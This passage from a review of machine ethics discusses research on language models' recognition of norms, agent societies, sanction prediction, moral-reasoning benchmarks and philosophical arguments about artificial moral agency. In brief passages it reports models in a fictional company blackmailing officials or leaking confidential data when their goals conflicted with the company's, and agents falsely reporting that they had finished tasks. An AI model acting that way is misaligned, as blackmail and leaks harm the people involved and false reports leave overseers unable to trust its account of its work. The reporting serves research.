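Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether language models can recognise a norm, a violation and a sanction. They used six versions of a story for each of five everyday norms, such as knocking before entering a room and not littering. In two versions, a character follows the norm, with or without praise. In three, a character breaks it and gets no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the last, a bystander scolds the offender and punishes other bystanders for failing to react. This follows a metanorm, a norm about how to respond to violations of other norms.

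Five models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-2.5VL, Intern-VL3 and Llama 4 Maverick) answered eight questions about each story, once from text and once from a four-panel comic strip. Their accuracy averaged 95% on text and 84% on images. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% on text and 92.5% on images, and Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 92% and about 77%. The metanorm stories were the hardest, with a median accuracy of 75%.

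These averages obscure a weakness in recognising metanorms. Only one question asks whether somebody punishes those who fail to punish, and the right answer is "no" in five of the six versions, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 83% of the time. Many of the models got this question wrong in the version where the answer was "yes", which is the only version that tests whether they can recognise a metanorm.

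GPT-4o also wrote the stories and drew the comics. Chowdhury and colleagues checked for bias by having a different program draw the littering comics, and GPT-4o still came first. That check does not cover the text stories.

### A village of eighteen agents

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, simulated a village whose members judge one another every round. They wanted to test an idea of the Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong, who described rural society as circles around each person, with obligation and cooperation weakening towards the outer circles.

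The village has two families of six agents and six agents without relatives. All the agents produce three kinds of goods for thirty rounds. In one condition all agents start with the same skills, and in the other each group is good at producing something different. DeepSeek-V3 runs the agents in the main experiment, and Ji and colleagues repeated parts of it with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

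In each round, the program sorts the agents into communities, and the members of each community discuss who should do what work. Every agent then decides for itself how to divide its labour, and the community pools its goods and shares them out. Afterwards the agents assess one another in four steps:

1. Each agent rates every action it observed from 1 to 5 on five scales, including how far the action benefited or harmed the agent itself and how much respect it showed.
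2. The agent forms a moral judgment of each other agent's conduct over the whole round.
3. It revises its beliefs, desires and intentions, and sets a level from 1 to 5 for how much it trusts and identifies with each of the others.
4. It writes a plan for the next round.

In the second step, the agent is prompted to reflect, as a social agent, on another agent's overall conduct. The prompt includes the other agent's actions, the judging agent's ratings of them, and the judging agent's own family, skills, resources and current trust levels. It also includes an "ethical-judgmental bias", a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 that makes some agents stricter than others. The agent must return a verdict of one or two sentences and one of three labels: "Approbatory" for praise, "Repressive" for condemnation or "Restorative" for a desire to correct the other agent's behaviour.

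The first two labels match da Rocha Costa's praise and blame, and the third is closer to a demand that the offender put things right. There is no neutral label, so the judge must praise, condemn or correct even an agent that did nothing remarkable. The prompt neither states a norm nor asks the judge to name one, so when an agent is labelled "Repressive", the program has no separate record of which rule it broke. The judge also sees its own family ties and trust levels, so it could be lenient with relatives.

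It is unclear how the judgment reaches the third step. According to Ji and colleagues, the labels feed into the trust levels. But their published prompt for updating those levels does not include the moral judgment among its inputs, and it restricts the agent to the information listed. The inputs do include a factual summary of the round, so if the program uses the prompt as published, an agent's judgments and trust levels may agree only because both depend on the same events. The judgments appear in the prompt for the fourth step, so they can influence what an agent plans to do.

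Trust levels have practical consequences. When the program forms communities, it links two agents with probability

`p = 0.1 × (s − 1) + ε`

where s is the average of their trust levels towards each other and ε is a random number between 0 and 0.3. Two agents that fully trust each other have a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, and two that distrust each other completely have one between 0 and 0.3. An agent that loses the others' trust may therefore end up outside the community whose goods it wants to share. The village has no other sanction.

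### What emerged, and what was built in

Ji and colleagues report that the agents spontaneously reproduced the main features of Fei's theory. When all agents had the same skills, 34.2% of work proposals went to members of the proposer's own family, 34.3% went between families and unattached agents, and only 6.9% went from one family to the other.

The word "spontaneously" is too strong. The researchers set the family memberships and initial trust levels, and they added a "kinship protection floor", which presumably stops trust between relatives from falling too low. Agents talk only within communities that the program forms from trust levels, so relatives were likely from the start to keep working together.

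Family also mattered much more to trust than conduct did. In the DeepSeek runs, trust was 1.32 standard deviations higher between relatives than between others. Among unrelated agents, trust was only 0.30 standard deviations higher when one agent's perception of another was one standard deviation more favourable. Among relatives, the association was almost exactly zero. Ji and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since trust between relatives starts high and has little room to rise.

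The paper also reports that close relationships keep agents cooperating when returns are low. Fei's theory explains this by guanxi, personal ties that carry obligations. But the paper's comparison of the three language models supports the finding only for GPT-4o-mini. With DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini, agents with close ties did no better than others at matching their work to the community's needs when returns were low, and sometimes did worse.

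Ji and colleagues removed parts of the architecture to find out what the moral judgments contributed. The table shows how strongly trust levels were associated with moral judgments and with perceptions, measured here by how much an agent's ratings vary. Figures marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

| Language model | Judgment and trust | Perception and trust | Perception and trust, without the judgment step |
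|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.573 | 0.748 | 0.170 (n.s.) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.002 (n.s.) | 2.216 | −0.127 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.186 | 0.069 | −0.022 (n.s.) |

When the judgment step is removed, the positive link between perception and trust disappears in all three language models (last column). This contradicts Ji and colleagues' conclusion that perception and judgment contribute separately, which rests on the claim that removing one leaves the other's link with trust intact. GPT-4o-mini's moral judgments also had no measurable association with whom its agents trusted (first column), which is just as important for anyone who wants judgments to have effects.

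The researchers also removed perception, judgment and trust levels together. In the DeepSeek runs, the share of proposals that agents addressed to themselves then rose from 56% to 86%, and the share that crossed between families fell from 6.9% to 0.7%. Agents also had 70% less "decision authority", which measures how closely others' final work plans match the ones an agent proposed to them. Something in this combination therefore made agents pay attention to one another. It was probably not the moral judgment, because removing only that step raised average authority from 0.186 to 0.252 and slightly reduced the share of self-addressed proposals. Removing all three did not change how much agents specialised in particular kinds of work.

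The comparison across language models is also questionable. In the table comparing the full architecture with the reduced one, the values for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini match to the last decimal place on all four numerical indicators. Such a match is very unlikely for two different models, so one set may be a copying error.

### Talking it over

The village's discussions give some evidence about group deliberation. Each community holds two rounds of speeches and proposals, with no vote and no way to enforce an agreement. Ji and colleagues describe recurring roles in the transcripts. "Hawks" repeatedly set the agenda and put their family's interests first, while "Doves" appeal to trust, fairness and inclusion. "Elders" speak less often and turn a long discussion into a concrete plan that others accept.

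When skills were equal, agents that made more proposals had much more authority (a standardised coefficient of 0.82), while the coefficient for communication was only 0.05. This suggests that appeals to fairness mattered much less than concrete plans, but neither measure is ideal. An agent that proposes nothing to others automatically has an authority of zero, so part of the first result follows from how authority is defined. The communication score is another language model's rating of how complex a speech is, so it doesn't measure whether the speech made a moral argument. The agents were also discussing labour, not which norms to adopt.

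Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami in which agents communicating in ordinary language developed metanorms.

### Who may react, and how strongly

In the warehouse, C objected to A blaming B without asking first, not to A's opinion of B. People have many such expectations about who may react to an offence and how. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models share them.

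Researchers wrote male and female versions of 450 everyday norm violations, originally from Reddit. They then asked 871 people in the United States how the offender and observers would feel, and what the observers would and should do. The observers were family and close friends ("strong ties"), coworkers and acquaintances ("weak ties"), or strangers. The possible responses ranged from praise and doing nothing to gossip, avoidance, confrontation and informing an authority. Each participant rated three scenarios, and each scenario had at least three raters.

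People expected reactions to depend heavily on the relationship. Verbal or physical confrontation made up 35% of the responses they expected from strong ties, 12.5% from weak ties and 8% from strangers. Doing nothing made up 22%, 38% and 60%, respectively. People also expected observers to gossip more than they thought observers should.

Six language models answered the same questions: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3. Overall, they predicted sanctions in many cases where people expected none. The three smaller, openly available models overestimated gossip among weak ties by up to 66%. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models moved from gossip towards verbal confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

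The models also predicted less of a milder response, shame and guilt, than people did. The two made up about 19% of the emotions people expected in an offender's family and close friends, who may feel implicated and try to make amends. The models put the share at between 4% and 11%, and close to zero for more distant observers. If B's closest colleague were a language-model agent of this kind, it would be more likely to condemn B than to help B put the pallet back.

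Rai and colleagues reduced the responses to two categories, sanction and no sanction, and scored the models with F1. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model predicts most of the sanctions people expect and few that they don't. When models predicted what observers would do, average F1 fell from about 0.8 for strong ties to 0.7 for weak ties and 0.48 for strangers. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.69 for strong ties and 0.56 for weak ties, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

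Some of this fall could occur even if the models reasoned equally well about everyone, because F1 drops when expected sanctions are less common. Suppose a model correctly predicts 80% of expected sanctions and wrongly predicts a sanction in 30% of the other cases. Its F1 is about 0.85 if people expect a sanction in 78% of cases, but about 0.71 if they expect a sanction in 40%.

The average also doesn't show how the models differed. On questions about strangers, Llama 4 Scout recognised 96% of the reactions people expected, but people expected only 69% of the reactions it predicted. Claude recognised 73% of the reactions people expected, and people expected 80% of those it predicted. A moderator built on Llama 4 Scout would probably intervene too often, while one built on Claude would miss more cases where intervention was appropriate.

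The study compares models with people's expectations, not with observers' actual behaviour. Rai and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how strictly others enforce norms, so the models may exaggerate a human error. They suggest that training text contains more outrage than everyday tolerance, and that later training may reward firm condemnation, but did not test either explanation. In a society of agents, the bias could reinforce itself. If agent A expects agent C to punish it for staying silent about agent B, A has a reason to blame B even when it considers the offence trivial.

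### The dispute over moral reasoning

A morally competent agent should be able to work out what matters in a case and weigh it, as well as predict other people's reactions. In 2025 Chiu and colleagues published MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas with checklists written by philosophers. A language model writes an analysis of a dilemma, and another model checks whether the analysis meets each criterion. Strong models met only about 60–75% of the criteria, which seemed to show that they reason poorly about morality.

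Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the test is flawed because it judged the models' essays against checklists written by philosophers, and a good essay does not mention everything that might matter. They therefore asked models to write checklists too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the checklists from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered between 84% and 89% of the philosophers' points. Even those from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81%, although its essays had scored 54%.

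This is good evidence that the models can identify relevant considerations, but weaker evidence that they can reason with them, because a model can produce a checklist without reaching a conclusion or resolving conflicts between its entries. Scheduling assistant A, for example, could list honesty, privacy and C's convenience without being able to determine which should take priority.

Zhu and Lazar also found that the models' checklists contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers', across 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers. Many of these points concern how to think or frame an answer, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Excluding the category of practical wisdom and framing lowers the ratio to about 1.6. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more unique points than the models, 917 against 878. GPT-5.4 helped decide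 which points were unique and may have favoured its own checklists, which had by far the highest ratio, 4.44.

Zhu and Lazar's most debatable step was to revise the philosophers' checklists. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the criteria as too specific, and Zhu and Lazar had these rewritten. The average score of thirteen models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

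Zhu and Lazar infer that the original wording of the criteria made the models look worse than they were. Some criteria did combine several demands, and splitting or loosening these is reasonable, but more general criteria are easier for any model to meet. After the revision, GPT-5.4 scored 89.9% and Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, scored 89.0%. Either the two are almost equally good at moral analysis or the revised test can no longer distinguish between them. Nobody has given people the same essay task, so we don't know whether the original scores were below human level.

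Both sides could be right about different abilities. Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas with explicit analysis, and accept that a model may fail when it has to notice for itself what matters. They cite an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. An agent in a society has to notice what matters, because its moral problems are mixed in with everything else in its log.

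### When the moral choice costs something

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) measured language models' conduct directly by having them play repeated games in which the moral option earned less. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot that benefits everyone.

In one version of the dilemma, the agent runs a technology company and can train its product on data that either respects or violates users' privacy. If the market has 100 new users a month, two companies that respect privacy get 50 each. If only one violates privacy, it gets 75 and its rival gets 25. If both do, the scandal shrinks the market to 60 and each gets 30. In the other scenarios, agents can misreport earnings they have promised to share, or save money by harming the environment. The prompts did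 not include an instruction to maximise profit.

The researchers compared these scenarios with neutral versions of the same games. The table shows how often each model cooperated or, for the public goods game, the average share it contributed. It also shows how often the agent earned enough to continue after rounds where too low a payoff would end the game.

| Language model | Cooperation, neutral (%) | Cooperation, moral (%) | Survival, neutral (%) | Survival, moral (%) |
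|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 | 85.9 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 | 100 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 | 100 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 48.7 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 | 100 | 69.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 30.1 | 100 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 | 96.9 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 | 96.7 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0 | 7.9 | 100 | 100 |

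Every model cooperated more when the prompt gave the choice a moral meaning, but none did so consistently. The models that cooperated most also tended to survive least. In one published example, GPT-4o considers the extra profit and the chance that its rival will respect privacy, then chooses to violate privacy itself. Among the models trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 came last, but o3-mini came fifth.

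The score counts cooperation as the moral choice whatever the other player does. This is reasonable for privacy and pollution, where a rival's misconduct does not excuse harming the public. It is less clearly reasonable for the agreement to share earnings. In the main experiments, one opponent always cooperated and the other always defected, and many people would stop reporting honestly to a partner who had cheated them every month. A lower score there may reflect a norm of reciprocity as well as greed.

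Backmann and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so their ranking is a poor guide to current systems. The differences between models still matter for an open society. If C expects A to behave as GPT-4o-mini did, but A runs on Qwen3, C will trust A far too much.

### From stated judgment to conduct

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a "knowing-doing gap" between what models state and how they act. Its main moral example is a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, who gave models from several developers control of email accounts in a fictional company. The models had harmless business goals until the company changed direction or some other conflict arose. In some cases, models from every developer then committed malicious acts such as blackmailing officials or leaking confidential information, although they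 did well on ordinary tests of safety and moral judgment.

A good score on such tests therefore does not guarantee good conduct. But the models did not necessarily act against their own judgment, since the tests and the company presented different situations. A model might condemn blackmail in general but fail to recognise its own email as blackmail, or it might recognise the blackmail and send the email anyway. A closer test would first ask scheduling assistant A whether it may invent a class to avoid a meeting. In a separate conversation that does not include this question, the experimenter would then have C propose a meeting during A's gym visit. Repeating both parts many times would show how often A invents a class despite having said that it may not.

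Such a test would also have to vary the wording. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models' moral judgments change with the language of the prompt and the persona it assigns. In Backmann and colleagues' games, a moral setting more than tripled GPT-4o's rate of cooperation. Rai and colleagues did not vary their prompts, but they expect the punitive bias to survive rewording because it varies systematically with social distance. Until someone tests this, a programmer who rewrites an agent's instructions should assume its moral conduct may also change.

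Agents can also misdescribe what they have done. Van Duijn and colleagues recount a 2026 study in which Shapira and colleagues ran agents with memory, email and access to computer files for two weeks while twenty researchers interacted with them. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. A society that based its moral judgements on its members' reports would then praise agents for things they never did, so the warehouse robots would need a log that they cannot write themselves.

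## Whether such agents are moral agents

Warehouse robot A can store the judgment that robot B did wrong and refuse to work with B because of it. This does not show that B deserves blame, or that A would deserve blame if it had judged B unfairly. That a program represents moral judgments, that it acts on them, and that it can deserve blame are three separate claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

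Da Rocha Costa's moral model represents judgments but does not act on them, while the smart-grid learners behave as the judges want without holding any moral judgment. An agent that refuses to delegate work to a colleague with a bad image represents a judgment and acts on it. The claim about blame is harder to assess because philosophers disagree about what a moral agent needs.

### Moor's four grades

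In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor sorts machines by how much ethics they contain. The last column of the table applies his grades to systems described earlier.

| Grade | What it requires | Moor's example | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | actions with good or bad consequences, intended or not | a digital watch that helps its owner to be punctual | any warehouse robot |
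| Implicit ethical agent | ethical considerations built into the design | a cash machine that must give out the right amount | Alcaraz's taxi, once its stakeholder models are gone |
| Explicit ethical agent | working out what to do in varied situations, including when principles conflict | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws | the ethical stock traders, in a very narrow domain |
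| Full ethical agent | the abilities of an explicit agent, plus consciousness, intentionality and free will | a normal adult human | none that anyone has demonstrated |

Moor recommends that research aim for explicit ethical agents, which act from ethical principles and not merely in accordance with them. Such agents represent moral judgments and act on them, but the category leaves open whether they are conscious or deserve blame.

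Moor would judge a robot's competence by asking it to justify its decisions, because people often disagree about which decision is right. This works well for the stock traders, since a programmer can trace a refusal to trade to a particular moral rule. A language model, however, can write a persuasive justification that had no part in producing its decision, so the test works less well for it. Such a model could pass while acting merely in accordance with ethics.

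### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. They define agency relative to a level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to describe. At that level, an agent must meet three criteria:

- interactivity: it changes state in response to a stimulus
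- autonomy: it can change state without a stimulus
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes state

Morality then works as a threshold on the observed features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is "no reserved pallets taken", B becomes evil the first time it takes one, although A may still rate B's conduct at 0.8 and trust it.

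The choice of level can change the answer. A language model by itself does nothing until prompted, and its parameters usually stay fixed during use, so at that level it is neither autonomous nor adaptable. Each village agent consists of a language model and a program that prompts it every round and stores its trust levels. Taken as a whole, the agent acts without outside input and changes how it treats its neighbours.

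Adaptability also separates the earlier systems. The ethical stock traders apply several moral rules but fail because those rules are fixed. A smart-grid learner passes because it keeps revising its policy, even though it represents no moral rule.

Floridi and Sanders are asking what can be a source of good or evil, and they apply the term "moral agent" to animals and organisations as well as to artificial agents. Their argument does not imply that any of these deserves blame. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between computers and human moral agents.

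### The argument from consciousness

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma starts from the premise that a moral agent is accountable for its behaviour. To be accountable, an agent must be able to choose freely and must know right from wrong. Himma finds it reasonable to think that both require consciousness, and adds that praise and censure make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame. If so, a program without consciousness is not a moral agent, however sophisticated its computations.

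Himma divides knowledge of right and wrong into four abilities: understanding moral concepts, grasping basic principles, identifying the facts that make a rule relevant, and applying the rule to clear cases. Tests by Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that language models do fairly well at these, judged only by their answers. Himma's case against them therefore depends on the premise that these abilities, properly understood, require consciousness. Véliz defends a similar premise in *Moral zombies*, arguing that because algorithms lack sentience, they lack the moral understanding needed to be autonomous or accountable.

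The most detailed reply, Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), examines the necessary abilities one at a time. An agent that has never felt pain can still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler argues that this is enough for the agent to know its obligations. If it then helps a stranger because helping is right, it has acted for a moral reason and is praiseworthy.

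Semler's reply is strongest on knowledge and weaker on pride and shame. Semler concedes that praise would be out of place if its purpose were to make a nonconscious agent happy. Blame meant to make B feel guilty would also be out of place. But if blame is only a belief that B did wrong and could have responded to the reasons against the act, B's feelings matter much less.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, adds that people competently decide which non-human agents are moral agents without knowing which are conscious. This is good evidence that people don't use consciousness as the test, but it does not show that moral agency is possible without consciousness. Similarly, a buyer may be good at spotting forged paintings by style alone, even though whether a painting is a forgery depends on who painted it.

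Nobody has shown that any of the systems described so far is conscious, so Himma's argument gives no reason to count any of them as a moral agent. Under Semler's argument, a system could still be a moral agent, but only if it acted intentionally and responded to moral reasons.

### Intention and freedom

An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes the philosopher Deborah Johnson's claim that "intending to act is the locus of freedom". Johnson thinks this explains how two agents with the same beliefs and desires can behave differently. If moral agency requires this freedom and computers lack it, computers are not moral agents.

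A BDI agent's "intention" is a data structure that the program computes from other data structures. Two stock-trading agents with the same beliefs, desires, rules and ranking will select the same trades unless there is a tie. Two copies of a language model may respond differently to the same prompt, but usually because the software picks words partly at random. This randomness does not make the model freer, just as flipping a coin before taking a pallet would not make a robot freer.

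Semler and Gudmunsen both reply that having an intention requires only the right functional states. On this view, B intends to fill an order if it has adopted the goal, plans how to achieve it and acts on the plan. Gudmunsen thinks many artificial agents already have such states. This answers the objection that machines lack intentions, but not the one that they lack freedom.

Moor responds to the point about freedom by supposing that people have free will and robots do not. He says people may need free will to overcome temptation and self-interest, but engineers could build a robot that resists both. He compares such a robot to a chess program, which plays well without free will. The comparison supports trusting a robot's decisions, but it does not support blaming the robot, since nobody thinks a chess program deserves blame for a bad move.

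Himma's example of lost freedom is a person who becomes uncontrollably angry after someone injects them with a drug. The direct cause of the behaviour lies outside the person. A robot's program is part of the robot, so requiring the direct cause to be internal does not by itself rule out free choice by robots. The programmer is a more distant cause, as parents are of a child's character.

Gudmunsen nevertheless thinks design is a serious obstacle, because designed systems generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, although some kinds of design might avoid the problem. Another obstacle is relying on others for moral answers, which the smart-grid learners do completely. Gudmunsen therefore suggests evolving artificial moral agents. Nallur and Collier's proposed tournament, in which agents negotiate codes and the successful ones reproduce, would partly do this. But its designers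 would still choose the games and make it impossible for agents to break a code they had accepted.

### Responding to reasons

Even if consciousness is unnecessary and functional intentions are enough, a moral agent must still respond to moral reasons. Semler divides this into three abilities. The agent must notice which features of a situation matter morally, treat them as reasons for or against acting, and be able to change its decision when the reasons change.

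The stock traders can do all this within their small domain. They detect that a company produces nuclear power, count this against a trade, and would decide differently if the company had a different record. But Semler also requires moral understanding, which includes explaining a reason and applying it to a similar new case. If a trader's programmers had listed nuclear producers but not coal producers, the trader could not apply the same environmental objection to coal.

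A smart-grid learner fails earlier, because it receives only a score and not the consideration behind it. Alcaraz's taxi comes closer to treating wrongness as a reason, since it prioritises avoiding violations over reward. But it also lacks the reasons once its stakeholder models are removed.

Language models are better than the traders at listing relevant considerations and explaining them in new cases. It is less clear that those considerations control the models' actions, since irrelevant emotional details can also sway their judgments. A useful test would change one detail at a time. If B respects a reservation, it should behave differently when D cancels the reservation, but not when D's message just sounds sadder.

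Véliz objects that a moral agent must also feel moved by reasons. Semler replies that people often follow their reasoning without such a feeling, or despite a contrary one, and we still count them as responding to reasons. This reply seems right for single decisions, but it is less conclusive for a being that never feels anything, because a person who makes one decision without feeling has had moral feelings throughout their life.

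### Moral roles without moral agency

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, reserves the term "moral agent" for beings that can reason about right and wrong, that others expect to behave morally, and that are responsible for what they do. He expects some machines to meet the first two requirements but doubts that they can be responsible, since they lack free will and cannot feel pleasure or pain. He suggests calling them "quasi-moral agents", and considers it unsatisfactory to drop responsibility from the definition, as Floridi and Sanders do.

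For artefacts in general, Brey proposes the term "moral factor", which covers anything that helps determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. Factors can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. A speed bump is an intentional positive factor in safe driving, while a pothole that slows cars down is an accidental one. In the warehouse, the reservation database is an intentional positive factor, and a scanner that wrongly shows D's pallet as free is an accidental negative one.

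Brey calls the study of such arrangements structural ethics. It examines how people and things together produce an outcome, and how to rearrange them to produce a better one. An investigator can use the analysis to assign responsibility, but only to the humans involved.

The sociologist Bruno Latour would dispute this asymmetry. As Brey describes Latour's view, a driver fastens a seat belt partly because of a warning light, its engineers and the police, so human conduct depends on a network just as a speed bump's effect does. Brey answers that the driver has their own beliefs and desires, whereas a speed bump has only the purpose its designers gave it.

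That answer is convincing for speed bumps but less so for B. Its programmers intended it to ship urgent orders, but none intended it to take D's pallet at 10:00, a goal B computed itself. Brey also argues that people can reason with a human being but can only rebuild or remove a speed bump. People can now argue with a language-model agent too, and sometimes change what it does. His case against full moral agency for such machines must therefore rest mainly on responsibility.

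### Language models and accountability

The arguments so far depend on some property inside the machine. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that accountability depends instead on a position in a social practice. To make a commitment, a speaker must take part in a practice where others can challenge and sanction the speaker and withdraw its entitlements. In Fenoglio's view, language models produce sentences that people treat as claims or promises, but only people judge whether those sentences are correct and are accountable for using them. Responsibility therefore cannot pass to the machine, however capable it becomes.

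Semler and Fenoglio can therefore agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is accountable. If scheduling assistant A promises C that it will attend a meeting, Semler would ask whether A can understand and act on the reasons for keeping a promise. Fenoglio would ask whether A has the standing to make a promise, or whether A's user has made it through A.

The village of language-model agents is a difficult case for Fenoglio, whose argument concerns exchanges between a model and a person. The village agents judge one another, and an agent that loses the others' trust may lose access to a community's goods. This looks like challenge, sanction and lost entitlement. Fenoglio could answer that the goods are numbers in a simulation and the agents have nothing at stake. But whether an agent has something at stake seems to be a fact about the agent, so this answer would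 bring back the search for inner properties that Fenoglio wanted to avoid.

Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position. A company could take a small step in that direction by requiring an agent to pay for broken promises from the agent's own account. But if the company refilled the account whenever it ran low, the company would still be paying.

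### Blaming the robot or its makers

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness does not require the agent to be conscious, free or accountable. A modeller who supplied the probabilities could calculate it even for a thermostat. A high degree of blameworthiness therefore leaves open whether it makes sense to blame the agent.

This matters when a program divides blame. Suppose the warehouse operator could have installed a check that stops robots from taking reserved pallets. Either the check or restraint by B would have reduced the probability of D's loss by 0.9, at no cost. The Shapley value assigns 0.45 to B and 0.45 to the operator. If the modeller instead treats B as part of the operator's equipment, the operator receives the full 0.9. The operator's share doubles because of a decision about moral agency that the modeller made before the calculation. If the modeller keeps B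 as a candidate for blame but nobody can hold B to account, then nobody answers for B's half.

The choice also depends on the purpose of blame. Brey contrasts the view that people should receive blame because they deserve it with the view that blame should encourage better conduct. The choice depends on whether B can deserve anything under the first view, and on what blame will change under the second. A low score can improve a smart-grid learner's behaviour, but it has no effect on a stock-trading agent with fixed rules unless a programmer notices and rewrites the rules. Moor would hold a faulty robot causally responsible and repair it, without supposing that it deserves punishment.

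Behdadi and Munthe consider the dispute over artificial moral agency conceptually confused and of little practical use. They would instead ask how, and how far, to include artificial agents in practices that normally assume moral agency. In the warehouse, the answer could differ from one practice to another. Robots could lower their opinion of B and demand an explanation from it, because both help them decide whom to work with, while D's owner could still send the bill to the operator.

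The same paper on designing artificial agents asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour. Even if the designer could not have predicted a particular act, releasing a system that rewrites its own rules was still a decision. An investigator can ask what risks the designer foresaw, what limits were available and what drawbacks those limits would have had. Answering these questions requires records of who wrote the rules, who approved them and who could have stopped the robot. Da Rocha Costa's moral model stores this information only if those people are among its agents.
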